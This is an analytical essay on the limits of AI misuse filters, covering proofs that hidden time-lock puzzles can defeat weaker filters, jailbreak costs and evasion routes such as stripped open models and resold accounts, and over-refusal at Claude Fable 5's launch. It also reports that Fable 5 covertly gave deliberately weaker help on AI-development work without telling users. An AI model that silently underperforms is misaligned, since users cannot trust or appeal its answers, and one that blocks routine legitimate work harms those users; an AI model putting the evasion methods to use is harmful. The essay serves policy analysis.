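The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed these in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future: anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed number of steps. In their version, the solver has to compute

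$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n=pq$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder on division by $n$. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The puzzle's maker knows the prime numbers $p$ and $q$ and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With the toy values $p=11$ and $q=13$, a million squarings shrink to an exponent below 120, which needs about a dozen multiplications at most. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody else can work them out from $n$.

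The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Each adversarial prompt hides a request that can be read only by solving a puzzle, which the altered model has time to do and the filter doesn't. If a fast filter could tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones, it could be used to learn quickly about the contents of an unsolved puzzle, which the assumption rules out. Nobody has proved the assumption. A large quantum computer would break the puzzles based on squaring, but cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from a different problem that may withstand one.

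This proof would fail without the gap in computing power, because the filter could solve the puzzle too. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that the gap also makes filters attractive, since they have to be smaller and quicker than the model they protect. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Gluch, gives two more reasons to assume the gap. If a filter could do everything the model can, people could use the filter and discard the untrusted model. They would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, which is the problem they started with.

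Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result that cover every filter running in polynomial time, including filters more powerful than the model. These versions need weaker assumptions about cryptography, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published encryption key.

A filter that reads the answer has more information, but Theorem 4 shows that this isn't always enough. For any model, there is an altered model and a measure of harm such that the altered model's answers are harmful by that measure, and no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can tell them from the original model's answers. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, so neither the model nor the filter has access to it in advance. Ball and colleagues imagine a hard-to-see harm of this kind, a business plan that cuts costs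 by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so Theorem 4 doesn't rule out catching plainly written instructions for a bomb.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems prove that some models can't be filtered, but neither proves that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their first proof is contrived, since it looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves it and carries out whatever it finds. Marinov and Fitzgerald say that the result doesn't show that a fixed, honestly trained model can be broken, because the proof replaces that model with a new one. Quanta Magazine overstates the results when it concludes that "there's always going to be a way to break through".

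The theorems also don't establish an error rate for a deployed system. A filter could stop 99.9% of the dangerous requests people send and still fail on every prompt in the proof. Those failures matter a great deal if one determined attacker can cause a catastrophe, but much less if the aim is to reduce a common crime.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, defends the use of a contrived model. It argues that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample shows that no such filter exists. This is a good argument for a regulator that distrusts developers, and the paper accordingly suggests giving auditors access to a model's internals. The argument is weaker for a company filtering a model it trained. Reflection AI's detector and the first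 stage of Anthropic's filter both read the model's activations, so the theorems, which cover outside filters, don't apply to them.

It is also unclear whether real filters are weak enough for Theorem 1 to apply. In Marinov and Fitzgerald's formal statement, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is roughly the number of steps the model takes and $\varepsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a million. Ball and colleagues give Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 as an example of a real gap, with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against many more in GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 were a hundred times larger, the gap would be far smaller than a factor of a million. On the other hand, the theorem counts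 only steps that must happen one after another, and a classifier that reads a prompt in one pass takes few of these, while a model that reasons at length before it answers takes many. A company therefore can't use the theorem to work out how large its filter has to be.

The 2026 paper adds an experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's refusals. An older version of Llama Guard let 34% of them through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. The computing gap probably didn't cause these poor results, because the older Llama Guard has eight billion parameters and one of the models it protected had only three billion.

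### Whether judgment needs the whole model

In 2025 Ball and colleagues concluded that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. By 2026 the claim no longer appeared in their paper's title or abstract. The paper now ends with a demand that at least as many resources be invested in safety as in capability.

The original claim is stronger than the theorems support. Theorem 1 only rules out a judge that is much weaker than the model and can't inspect its internals. A separate judge as capable as the model remains possible, as Marinov and Fitzgerald acknowledge, although it might be vulnerable to different tricks. The judge's job is very different from the model's, which they overlook when they object that such a judge could replace the model. A judge only has to answer yes or no, while the model may write programs and run them, so an untrustworthy judge has far fewer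 ways to do damage. A company could reasonably trust a system to review requests without trusting it to act on them.

Theorem 4 may not be better support, although even a stronger judge fails there. Ball and colleagues conclude from it that carrying out an output in the world may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. If so, a well-meaning model couldn't foresee the harm in its own answer either, and building the judgment into the model would gain nothing.

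The later demand for equal resources doesn't follow either, because Theorem 1 compares how long a filter and a model run on the worst possible prompts. It doesn't show how a company should divide its research budget, or how much computing a filter needs for the prompts people usually send.

It still seems right, more narrowly, that a filter can't check what it lacks the computing power to work out, and that limiting a filter to very little computing power therefore makes it less secure. But when a teacher and a poisoner send the same message, a more capable judge is no better than a simple one at telling their purposes apart.

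### Weapons in print files

Detecting gun parts is a fairer test of what software can recognise, because California's rules require the software only to identify the object. Two overlapping groups of researchers at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo tried this in 2018, when image-recognition networks were much simpler than today's.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, sorted 30 models from Thingiverse, a website where people share printable designs, into ten classes. Four classes were guns or gun parts, and the other six included toy guns, gun-like objects, cups and a horse. The researchers turned each model in steps of 15 degrees, projected it onto three flat planes, and rotated and mirrored the results to make 61,340 greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels. A small neural network trained on most of these images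 classified 98.16% of the remaining 9,500 correctly.

That figure is high partly because the test was easy. The researchers kept only the images that a person could recognise, whereas a printer's owner can place a part in any position. The more than 61,000 images came from just 30 objects, an average of about 2,000 each, so the network had almost certainly seen the test objects from other angles. It showed that it could recognise a familiar gun from a new angle, which is much easier than recognising a gun it has never seen.

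The companion study, *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), worked from the instructions that a printer receives. It used 22 models, again in ten classes, and 62,200 larger images of the finished shapes. The best accuracy was 92.1% with one view of each object and 93.6% with three views combined. The extra views helped even though people couldn't recognise the object in many of them.

The same researchers also simulated a printer that has no access to the file and uses a camera to monitor the object as it prints. The software classified the partial object after every five layers and stopped when its average confidence in one class passed a threshold. A complete print took about 100 of these five-layer steps on average.

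| Confidence required | Average step at which it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 44.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 68.5% |
| 0.7 | 71 | 78.4% |

The software's early decisions were hardly better than guessing among ten classes. It reached 78.4% accuracy only after the printer had built most of the object. Checking the file before printing starts is more accurate and more useful, which supports the approach of the recent laws.

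Even the 98.16% result would be unusable as a reason to block prints. Suppose one job in 10,000 is a gun part and the network makes errors at the same rate on guns and on other objects. A million jobs then include 100 gun parts, of which it catches about 98. It also flags 1.84% of the 999,900 harmless jobs, or about 18,400. By the base-rate formula,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.0001\times 0.9816}{0.0001\times 0.9816+0.9999\times 0.0184}\approx 0.5\%$$

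so there are nearly 190 false flags for every gun part caught. The assumption of equal errors is a simplification. The published accuracy covers all ten classes, and taking a pistol for a revolver counts as an error there, although a printer should refuse both.

Later work has done much better on a narrower task. Columbia University's surface-vibration method missed only two of about 4,000 altered copies of 28 known conversion devices and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models. Two neural networks, one that used pictures of the object and one that used points sampled from its surface, did almost as well. Companies have been working on the problem too. *Daring AM* describes a blocking system from Print&Go and an algorithm for identifying gun parts that the printing platform 3DPrinterOS developed with Montclair State University.

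Finding no false alarms in 1,000 models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, and a million jobs would produce about 3,000 false flags. Columbia suggests that a deployed detector should flag fewer than one harmless file in 10,000 and miss fewer than one device in 1,000, and estimates that guaranteeing those rates would take 10 to 100 times more data. If a detector only just met both targets, a million jobs that included 100 gun parts would produce about 100 catches and 100 false flags. Half of the flags would then be right, compared with half of one percent.

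Software can recognise known objects well, perhaps well enough to block them. These studies did not test whether it could recognise a gun part of an entirely new design.

### Whether refusals follow stated intent

For AI models, the equivalent of an easy test is a request that states its purpose. The harmless and harmful versions are then worded differently, so the identical-request argument doesn't apply and a good detector should succeed.

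Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined whether four openly available models can recognise harmful purpose. One test used a series of requests worded as similarly as possible, each with a worse purpose than the last. An illustrative series starts with help setting a monthly budget, moves on to keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold and then hiding income from the tax authority, and ends with laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

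OLMo-3, a model from the research institute Ai2, barely responded to the difference. It refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of requests at successive levels of severity, so it answered most requests even at the highest level. Llama 3.1, from Meta, refused nine of ten requests with harmful intent. These numbers come from very few requests, and Llama's nine refusals show that it reacts to harmful intent, but not that its refusals rise steadily with severity. Still, the large difference between the models suggests that recognising a stated purpose depends heavily on a model's training.

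OLMo's failure to refuse didn't mean it had failed to understand. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests, one acceptable and one not, and copied patterns associated with moral content from the model's internal activity on one request to its activity on the other. As he copied more of these patterns, the effect on the model's moral judgment kept growing, up to 66% of the effect of copying all the activity. The effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. OLMo's refusals seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while its judgments of right and wrong draw on much more. In Llama the two effects were about equal. The contrast within OLMo is only suggestive, because with 42 pairs the uncertainty range for the overall difference included zero.

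If that finding holds up, companies can fix some missed refusals through training, because the model already has the information. A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, had a different weakness. The researcher could change its decisions by supplying an argument. Arguing that a request was innocent reversed six of ten refusals, and arguing that it was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests. A model that weighs reasons can correct its own mistakes, but a false argument may change its decision as easily as a true one.

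*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports how often a small Qwen model refused 24 dual-use requests, each written in three versions. The model refused 62% of the requests when the user gave no reason, 71% when the reason was harmful and 33% when it was innocent. An innocent reason roughly halved the refusals, although the model could not check it, and the model still answered 29% of the requests that came with an openly harmful reason. The exact rates mean little with one model and 24 requests, but the direction is what one would expect from a system that relies on users' stated reasons.

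The models that AI companies now sell are far larger than any of these and probably recognise stated intent better. But OpenSafeIntent, which included larger models, found that rewording an ambiguous request often changed whether the answer was safe.

Measuring a detector's accuracy also requires someone to decide which requests a model should refuse. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found that people disagreed about whether AI models should answer everyday requests with ambiguous intent, and that many favoured answering some of them despite the risk of misuse. When people disagree, a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on whose opinion the testers used.

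### Evidence that would settle the question

No detector that reads only the text can separate a harmful request from an identical legitimate one, but how much real misuse is worded like legitimate requests is an open question. AI companies could estimate this from accounts that investigators have tied to actual crimes. For each harmful request, researchers would look for the most similar requests from ordinary users and test whether a detector could tell them apart, first from the text alone and then with the account's history. If the text were enough in most cases, the problem of identical requests would matter little in practice. If the detector succeeded only with the history, companies would know how much using it improves detection and could weigh that against the loss of privacy. The sample would leave out misusers who were never caught, and their requests may be the hardest to distinguish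 from legitimate ones.

The decisive test for gun-part detection would mix ordinary jobs from real printers with gun-part designs that appeared after the detector's developers had finished their catalogue. About 30,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below one in 10,000. If the detector also caught most of the new designs, that would refute Stevenson's claim that reliable detection is impossible. If it caught only altered copies of old designs, that would confirm that the software recognises a list of objects rather than guns in general.

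## How people who intend harm adapt

Tests on stored files or past requests measure a detector before anyone has tried to get around it. Once it is in use, a person whose request it refuses can give up, disguise the request, switch to a substitute, or use someone else's access. Bill Decker predicted that criminals would alter their gun designs or print them elsewhere, which are examples of disguise and substitution. The amount of harm a detector prevents therefore depends on how difficult or expensive these workarounds are, as well as on its accuracy.

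### When it pays to persist

Let $B$ be what a person expects to gain from the misuse, in money or in anything they would pay for. Let $E$ be the cost of evasion, meaning the cheapest way to get the result from the protected product, whether by disguise or through someone else's account. Let $S$ be the cost of the cheapest substitute. Both costs include time, money and the risk of getting caught, and $S$ also includes any loss because the substitute works less well. The person persists if

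$$B > \min(E, S)$$

and takes whichever route is cheaper. Legal penalties for circumvention work by raising $E$.

The partial-barrier argument relied on $g$, the chance that a person gives up after a refusal. In this model, $g$ is the share of refused people who expect to gain too little to justify either evading the detector or using the substitute. A better detector raises $g$ only while evasion is easier than using the substitute.

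In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse an AI model. Of these, 500 value the result at $50, 300 at $200, 150 at $1,000 and 50 at $10,000. A substitute costs $300.

| Cost of evasion | Give up | Evade | Switch to the substitute | Would give up if there were no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $250 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| $2,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 950 |
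| $20,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

Raising the cost of evasion from $20 to $250 makes 800 people give up. Once it passes $300, the other 200 switch to the substitute, and improving the detector further deters nobody. Without a substitute, raising the cost from $2,000 to $20,000 would have stopped the last 50. The price of the substitute matters just as much. If it fell to $100, then 300 of the people who had given up would come back, even though the detector hadn't changed.

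Real people don't know in advance how much effort it will take to evade a detector or switch to a substitute. Someone may give up after one refusal because they have never heard of the substitute, and someone else may spend weeks trying to evade the detector when a substitute was available. A detector that pushes people to a less effective tool can also reduce the harm they do, even if none of them gives up.

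Some substitutes are harmless. A drunk driver can take a taxi home without endangering anyone, so cheap substitutes make impairment detection more effective. But they make gun detection in printers less effective. California's law won't cover printers that people already own, so some gun makers already have a substitute. Lieb reports that some new printers cost as little as several hundred dollars, and older ones without the check will probably stay cheap for years. A teenager whose only printer is a new one would still have to find an older one.

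### The spam filter as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, is the founding mathematical treatment of this problem. People who built classifiers usually assumed that future data would resemble past data whatever the classifier did. Spammers broke that assumption by rewriting their messages once a filter began to block them. Developers usually responded by rebuilding the filter by hand each time.

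Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game. A spammer can change a message $x$ into another message $x'$ at some cost, since each changed word takes effort or makes the advertisement less persuasive. The spammer looks for the cheapest version that the filter lets through, and sends it if the gain exceeds the cost. Write $A(x)$ for the version the spammer ends up sending. The filter's designer can work out $A(x)$ in advance and then estimate how often spam will look like any given message $x'$:

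$$P_{\text{new}}(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum covers all the original spam that spammers would change into $x'$. An innocent-looking message therefore gets a higher spam score if spammers could easily produce it by altering their usual messages. In the researchers' experiments, a filter built this way greatly outperformed one trained in the ordinary way.

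The paper showed that designers can plan for adaptation instead of waiting for it, and that a detector's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to its accuracy once people respond. Designers therefore have reason to test detectors against people who change their methods, and to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Renaming a gun file is easy, but changing the shape of the frame may stop it from fitting commercial parts.

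A filter that anticipates disguise can also produce more false positives, because some legitimate messages look like disguised spam. The method also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose. In practice, a filter's designer has to guess how much effort or money a spammer will spend to get past it. A spammer who learns about the new filter can then respond again.

The 2004 game also doesn't include substitutes. A spammer who wants to reach a particular inbox has to get past its filter, but someone who wants a program for breaking into a network can ask a different AI model. The theory is a good guide to how $E$ changes, but it leaves out $S$, which may matter more for AI.

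### What evasion costs now

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by trying to get past their safeguards. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's, roughly 40 times as long.

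That is a large improvement for six months, but the institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The resulting answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A criminal group can easily pay for seven hours of an expert's time, although a curious teenager would struggle to get it.

More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That doesn't mean safeguards had weakened, and it could even be progress, because companies defend biology more heavily than most subjects and the institute usually finds safeguards elsewhere much easier to defeat.

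The cost of jailbreaking a model varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the group's automated toolkit. The researchers tested four models on chemical, biological and computer attacks, among other dangers, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 for all subjects and $24 for computer attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

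These amounts measure how hard the search is for someone who already has the toolkit, so a beginner would pay more. An expert might pay less, since expertise increased the number of working attacks about tenfold for some models. But the ranking probably partly reflects how much each company had invested in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort put into them. Models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

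Both sets of figures also describe the first person to find a way through. If finding it costs $F$ and $n$ people share the result, each of them pays on average

$$E = \frac{F}{n} + c$$

where $c$ is the cost of using it. A discovery that cost $14,000 would cost $14 each if 1,000 people shared it, plus $c$. The earlier model in the institute's comparison fell in 10 minutes because its weakness was already public. Expert hours therefore overstate the cost for everyone who comes later, unless the company repairs the weakness before it spreads.

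### Cheap models and resold accounts

A person who would be satisfied with any of the four models FAR.AI tested has no reason to attack the best-defended one. The cheapest attack costs $58, so making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to defeat wouldn't deter that person. Making Grok 4.5 harder to defeat would help, but only until Gemini 3.1 Pro became the easier target. FAR.AI predicts that attackers who meet a refusal will try other models. This is plausible, but FAR.AI's tests didn't examine how attackers behave.

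Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

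People who intend harm can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the person running it can leave out any separate filter. They can also buy access to a company's protected model from a reseller and use it through someone else's account, so any identity check applies to the wrong person. If many customers share an account, its history is also much less useful for judging any one of them.

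Neither option requires much skill. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that the safeguards on older open models "are easy to overcome" and that many attackers got what they wanted by starting a new session and trying again. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in. The instructions were rudimentary, but the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

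Open models can also do difficult work at a modest price. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that, in a controlled test, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The flaws already had fixes, but these hadn't yet reached users. For this kind of task, $S$ may therefore be close to $1,000 for anyone who can set the model up as well as the researchers did. A refusal from a better model would then deter only people who valued the attack at less than $1,000.

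The NCSC's account shows that attackers use substitutes and borrowed access, but not that refusals drove them to do so. Someone may pick an open model because it costs less or because no company can read the requests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Johnson and Martin, 2026) does not report how many attackers used each option. The market for resold access is perhaps better evidence that safeguards and account checks have some effect, since an attacker who was happy with a free open model wouldn't need a reseller. But low prices or anonymity could also explain the demand for resold access.

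According to Martin, the NCSC also said that these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability but made known kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more persistent. If so, refusing to explain such attacks would have withheld little secret information, and safeguards would mainly have made the attacks slower or more expensive.

### Repairs and updated lists

Once a company repairs a weakness on its own servers, anyone who relied on the old method needs a new one. The sooner the repair comes, the fewer people benefit from the work of finding each method. This is why some companies pay outsiders to report ways around their safeguards.

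The case of Claude Fable 5 shows that a repair can be fairly quick but disruptive. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak related to computer security. Anthropic dealt with the problem, and the model returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The episode is evidence that a company can close a particular hole within weeks, though other holes may have existed.

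Nobody can repair an open model after people have downloaded it. 3D printers can be updated, but an offline printer keeps its old list of gun parts until the owner installs a new one. Updates also work best against publicly shared designs, because the list's maintainers can find them. Someone who alters a design privately may never cause an update.

### Watching for repeated attempts

Monitoring matters because even a strong safeguard may fail if someone can try indefinitely. The security company Gray Swan tests newly released models by trying to get their help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026.

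If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone would have an even chance of getting through after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Now suppose that the company watches for failed attempts and closes the account after each one with probability $q$. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

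With a hypothetical $q$ of 10%, this is about 12% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 38% for Gemini 4 Neon. Without monitoring, a person who kept trying indefinitely would eventually succeed with either model. So a company can improve its protection considerably by reacting to failures, without making the model better at refusing.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a skilled person learns from each failure and some requests may never work. A banned person can also open another account. If each account had a 12% chance of success, a person would need about eight accounts on average to succeed, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how hard it is to open new ones. Identity checks make this harder, while resellers make it easier. Linking accounts that belong to the same person also helps, because a ban can then cover all of them.

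Anthropic's record of bans gives some evidence that monitoring finds misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI for attack tools such as malware. Their users had got at least some help before they were banned, so the bans limited misuse that the model's refusals had failed to prevent. The number of bans can't show how many misusers Anthropic missed, or how many of those it banned moved to an open model afterwards.

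Investigators have to change what they look for as attackers change. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* research found that the most dangerous users differed from others in the techniques they asked for, but not in the platform they used. Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as more attackers ask for advanced techniques. It thinks the better sign will be the software that an attacker builds around the model to link the stages of an attack. An espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it didn't use an unusual number of techniques.

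Refusals can also reveal information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a model's guardrails can point defenders to security flaws. An attacker who sees the same refusal might also infer that a flaw exists.

Defenders can also monitor the target instead of the tool. The NCSC says the attacks it has seen are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. In the model, a well-defended target lowers $B$, because the attacker expects to gain less whichever AI model they use. Defending the target is therefore a useful complement to refusal, particularly where cheap substitutes limit what refusal can do. Attacks may become harder to detect, since the agency warns that future tools could be stealthier. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 skilled attackers would very probably use AI automation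 to help them evade detection.

### Who still gives up

Supporters of built-in detection mostly hope to deter unskilled people, and there is some reason to think it can. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to defeat the better-protected model than the seven hours its experts took. This is the judgement of people who know the work well, but the institute hasn't published measurements of how long novices take.

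Refusals by the best-protected models probably deter fewer unskilled hackers than the models' test results suggest. The attacker in Argentina needed little skill, and FAR.AI found that someone could collect the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. The institute also found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Nobody has good data on how many people give up after a refusal. An AI company can see whether a user it refused comes back with a reworded request, but a user who doesn't come back may have lost interest or switched to a different model, so the company's records give only an upper limit on how many gave up. Researchers could get a better estimate by recruiting volunteers without technical training, giving them a harmless task that a model has been trained to refuse, and recording how many stop, rephrase or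 switch when other models are available. Volunteers have no criminal motive, so the results would be better evidence of how hard it is to rephrase or switch than of how determined real misusers are.

Deterrence is most plausible when a capability is so new that no substitute offers it. $S$ is then very high, and each improvement in the detector can make more people give up. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders can use the new capability themselves and prepare for others to get it. Eight months may be enough to find and repair many software flaws, but it is a short time to develop a vaccine, so the delay could help much less against a biological weapon.

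## Who pays when legitimate use is blocked

An honest user who gets a refusal can rephrase, find a substitute or give up, just as a misuser can. The harm depends mainly on what the software does after it flags someone. A second automated check takes a fraction of a second, while a flat refusal might waste an afternoon. A sober driver whose car won't start may miss a day's pay. Someone who loses an account can lose years of email and photographs, and a report to the police can start a criminal investigation. A detector that wrongly reports one user in 10,000 to the police can therefore do more damage than one that wrongly flags one in 20 and asks them to reword a question.

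False positives also fall very unevenly across users, so a security analyst might be blocked every day by a filter that most users would never notice. In a hypothetical example, a service handles a million legitimate sessions, of which 20,000 involve computer security work. Its detector wrongly flags 30% of the security sessions and 0.1% of the others, which makes 6,000 errors in the first group and 980 in the second. The overall false-positive rate is only 0.7%, but the security sessions, which are 2% of the total, account for 86% of the errors.

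### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations, but with stricter safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. An answer from a weaker model is usually better than none, so each mistaken flag did the user fairly little harm.

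Anthropic had made the filters stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner, and it aimed to reduce false positives after the launch. Biology had the broadest filter. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including those unrelated to viruses.

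Security researchers began complaining within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force as saying the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same article, reports that Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo said asking for secure code was enough to get moved to the older model. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the filters had rerouted his routine work on responding to break-ins and examining the evidence afterwards.

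People outside security had trouble too. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, and that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off the filter. In Rust, "unsafe" is a keyword that programmers have to type to use certain features. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the older model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

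Anthropic's main figure was that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate includes requests that the company had good reason to block, and it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook it for a false-positive rate and objected that legitimate security prompts had set off the filters far more often in tests. Both claims can easily be true, since 5% of all sessions could include most of the sessions in one profession.

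### Errors and deliberate blocks

Some complaints were about mistakes and others were about policy. After the launch, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Debugging, reading logs, analysing malware and responding to a break-in are all benign, so the blocks that Lee described were errors by the company's own standard. Authorised test attacks are in the second most dangerous group. Anthropic meant to block those for everyone until it could better limit them to people it knew were legitimate, which verified access now does.

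A better classifier helps Lee but not the professional tester, whose lawful work it would only block more reliably. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the count in its progress reports can fall to zero while every unverified tester is still refused.

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filters before loosening them. After the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak, the company trained a new security classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The company also said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws the jailbreak had exposed. Programmers were therefore interrupted more often to block something attackers could get elsewhere, although the new classifier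 did allow the model to return.

Anthropic expected its August update to the biology classifier to help students, doctors with clinical questions, and people who wanted to understand symptoms or lab results. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't rely on the model. The update reduced the total number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors affected researchers.

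The next version, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic reports in its safety document that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

Some users are also charged for false positives. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, but not for security requests blocked at the same stage. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. The reason is sensible, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked pays for the blocked request and again for the weaker model's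 answer.

### Limits that users couldn't see

A fourth restriction caused more anger than the other three, though Anthropic expected it to affect only 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the details in the model's 319-page safety document. If Fable 5 detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user.

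A hidden restriction harms an honest user much more than an open one. Someone who sees a refusal can use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build an experiment on it and spend days looking for the mistake. They also can't appeal, because they don't know the answer was restricted. Because the restriction is hidden, anyone in a related field has to wonder whether even good answers have been weakened.

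Goldman reports criticism from Anthropic's opponents and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company's conduct "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, pointed out that medical researchers who build AI tools for cancer or Alzheimer's disease might get worse help too.

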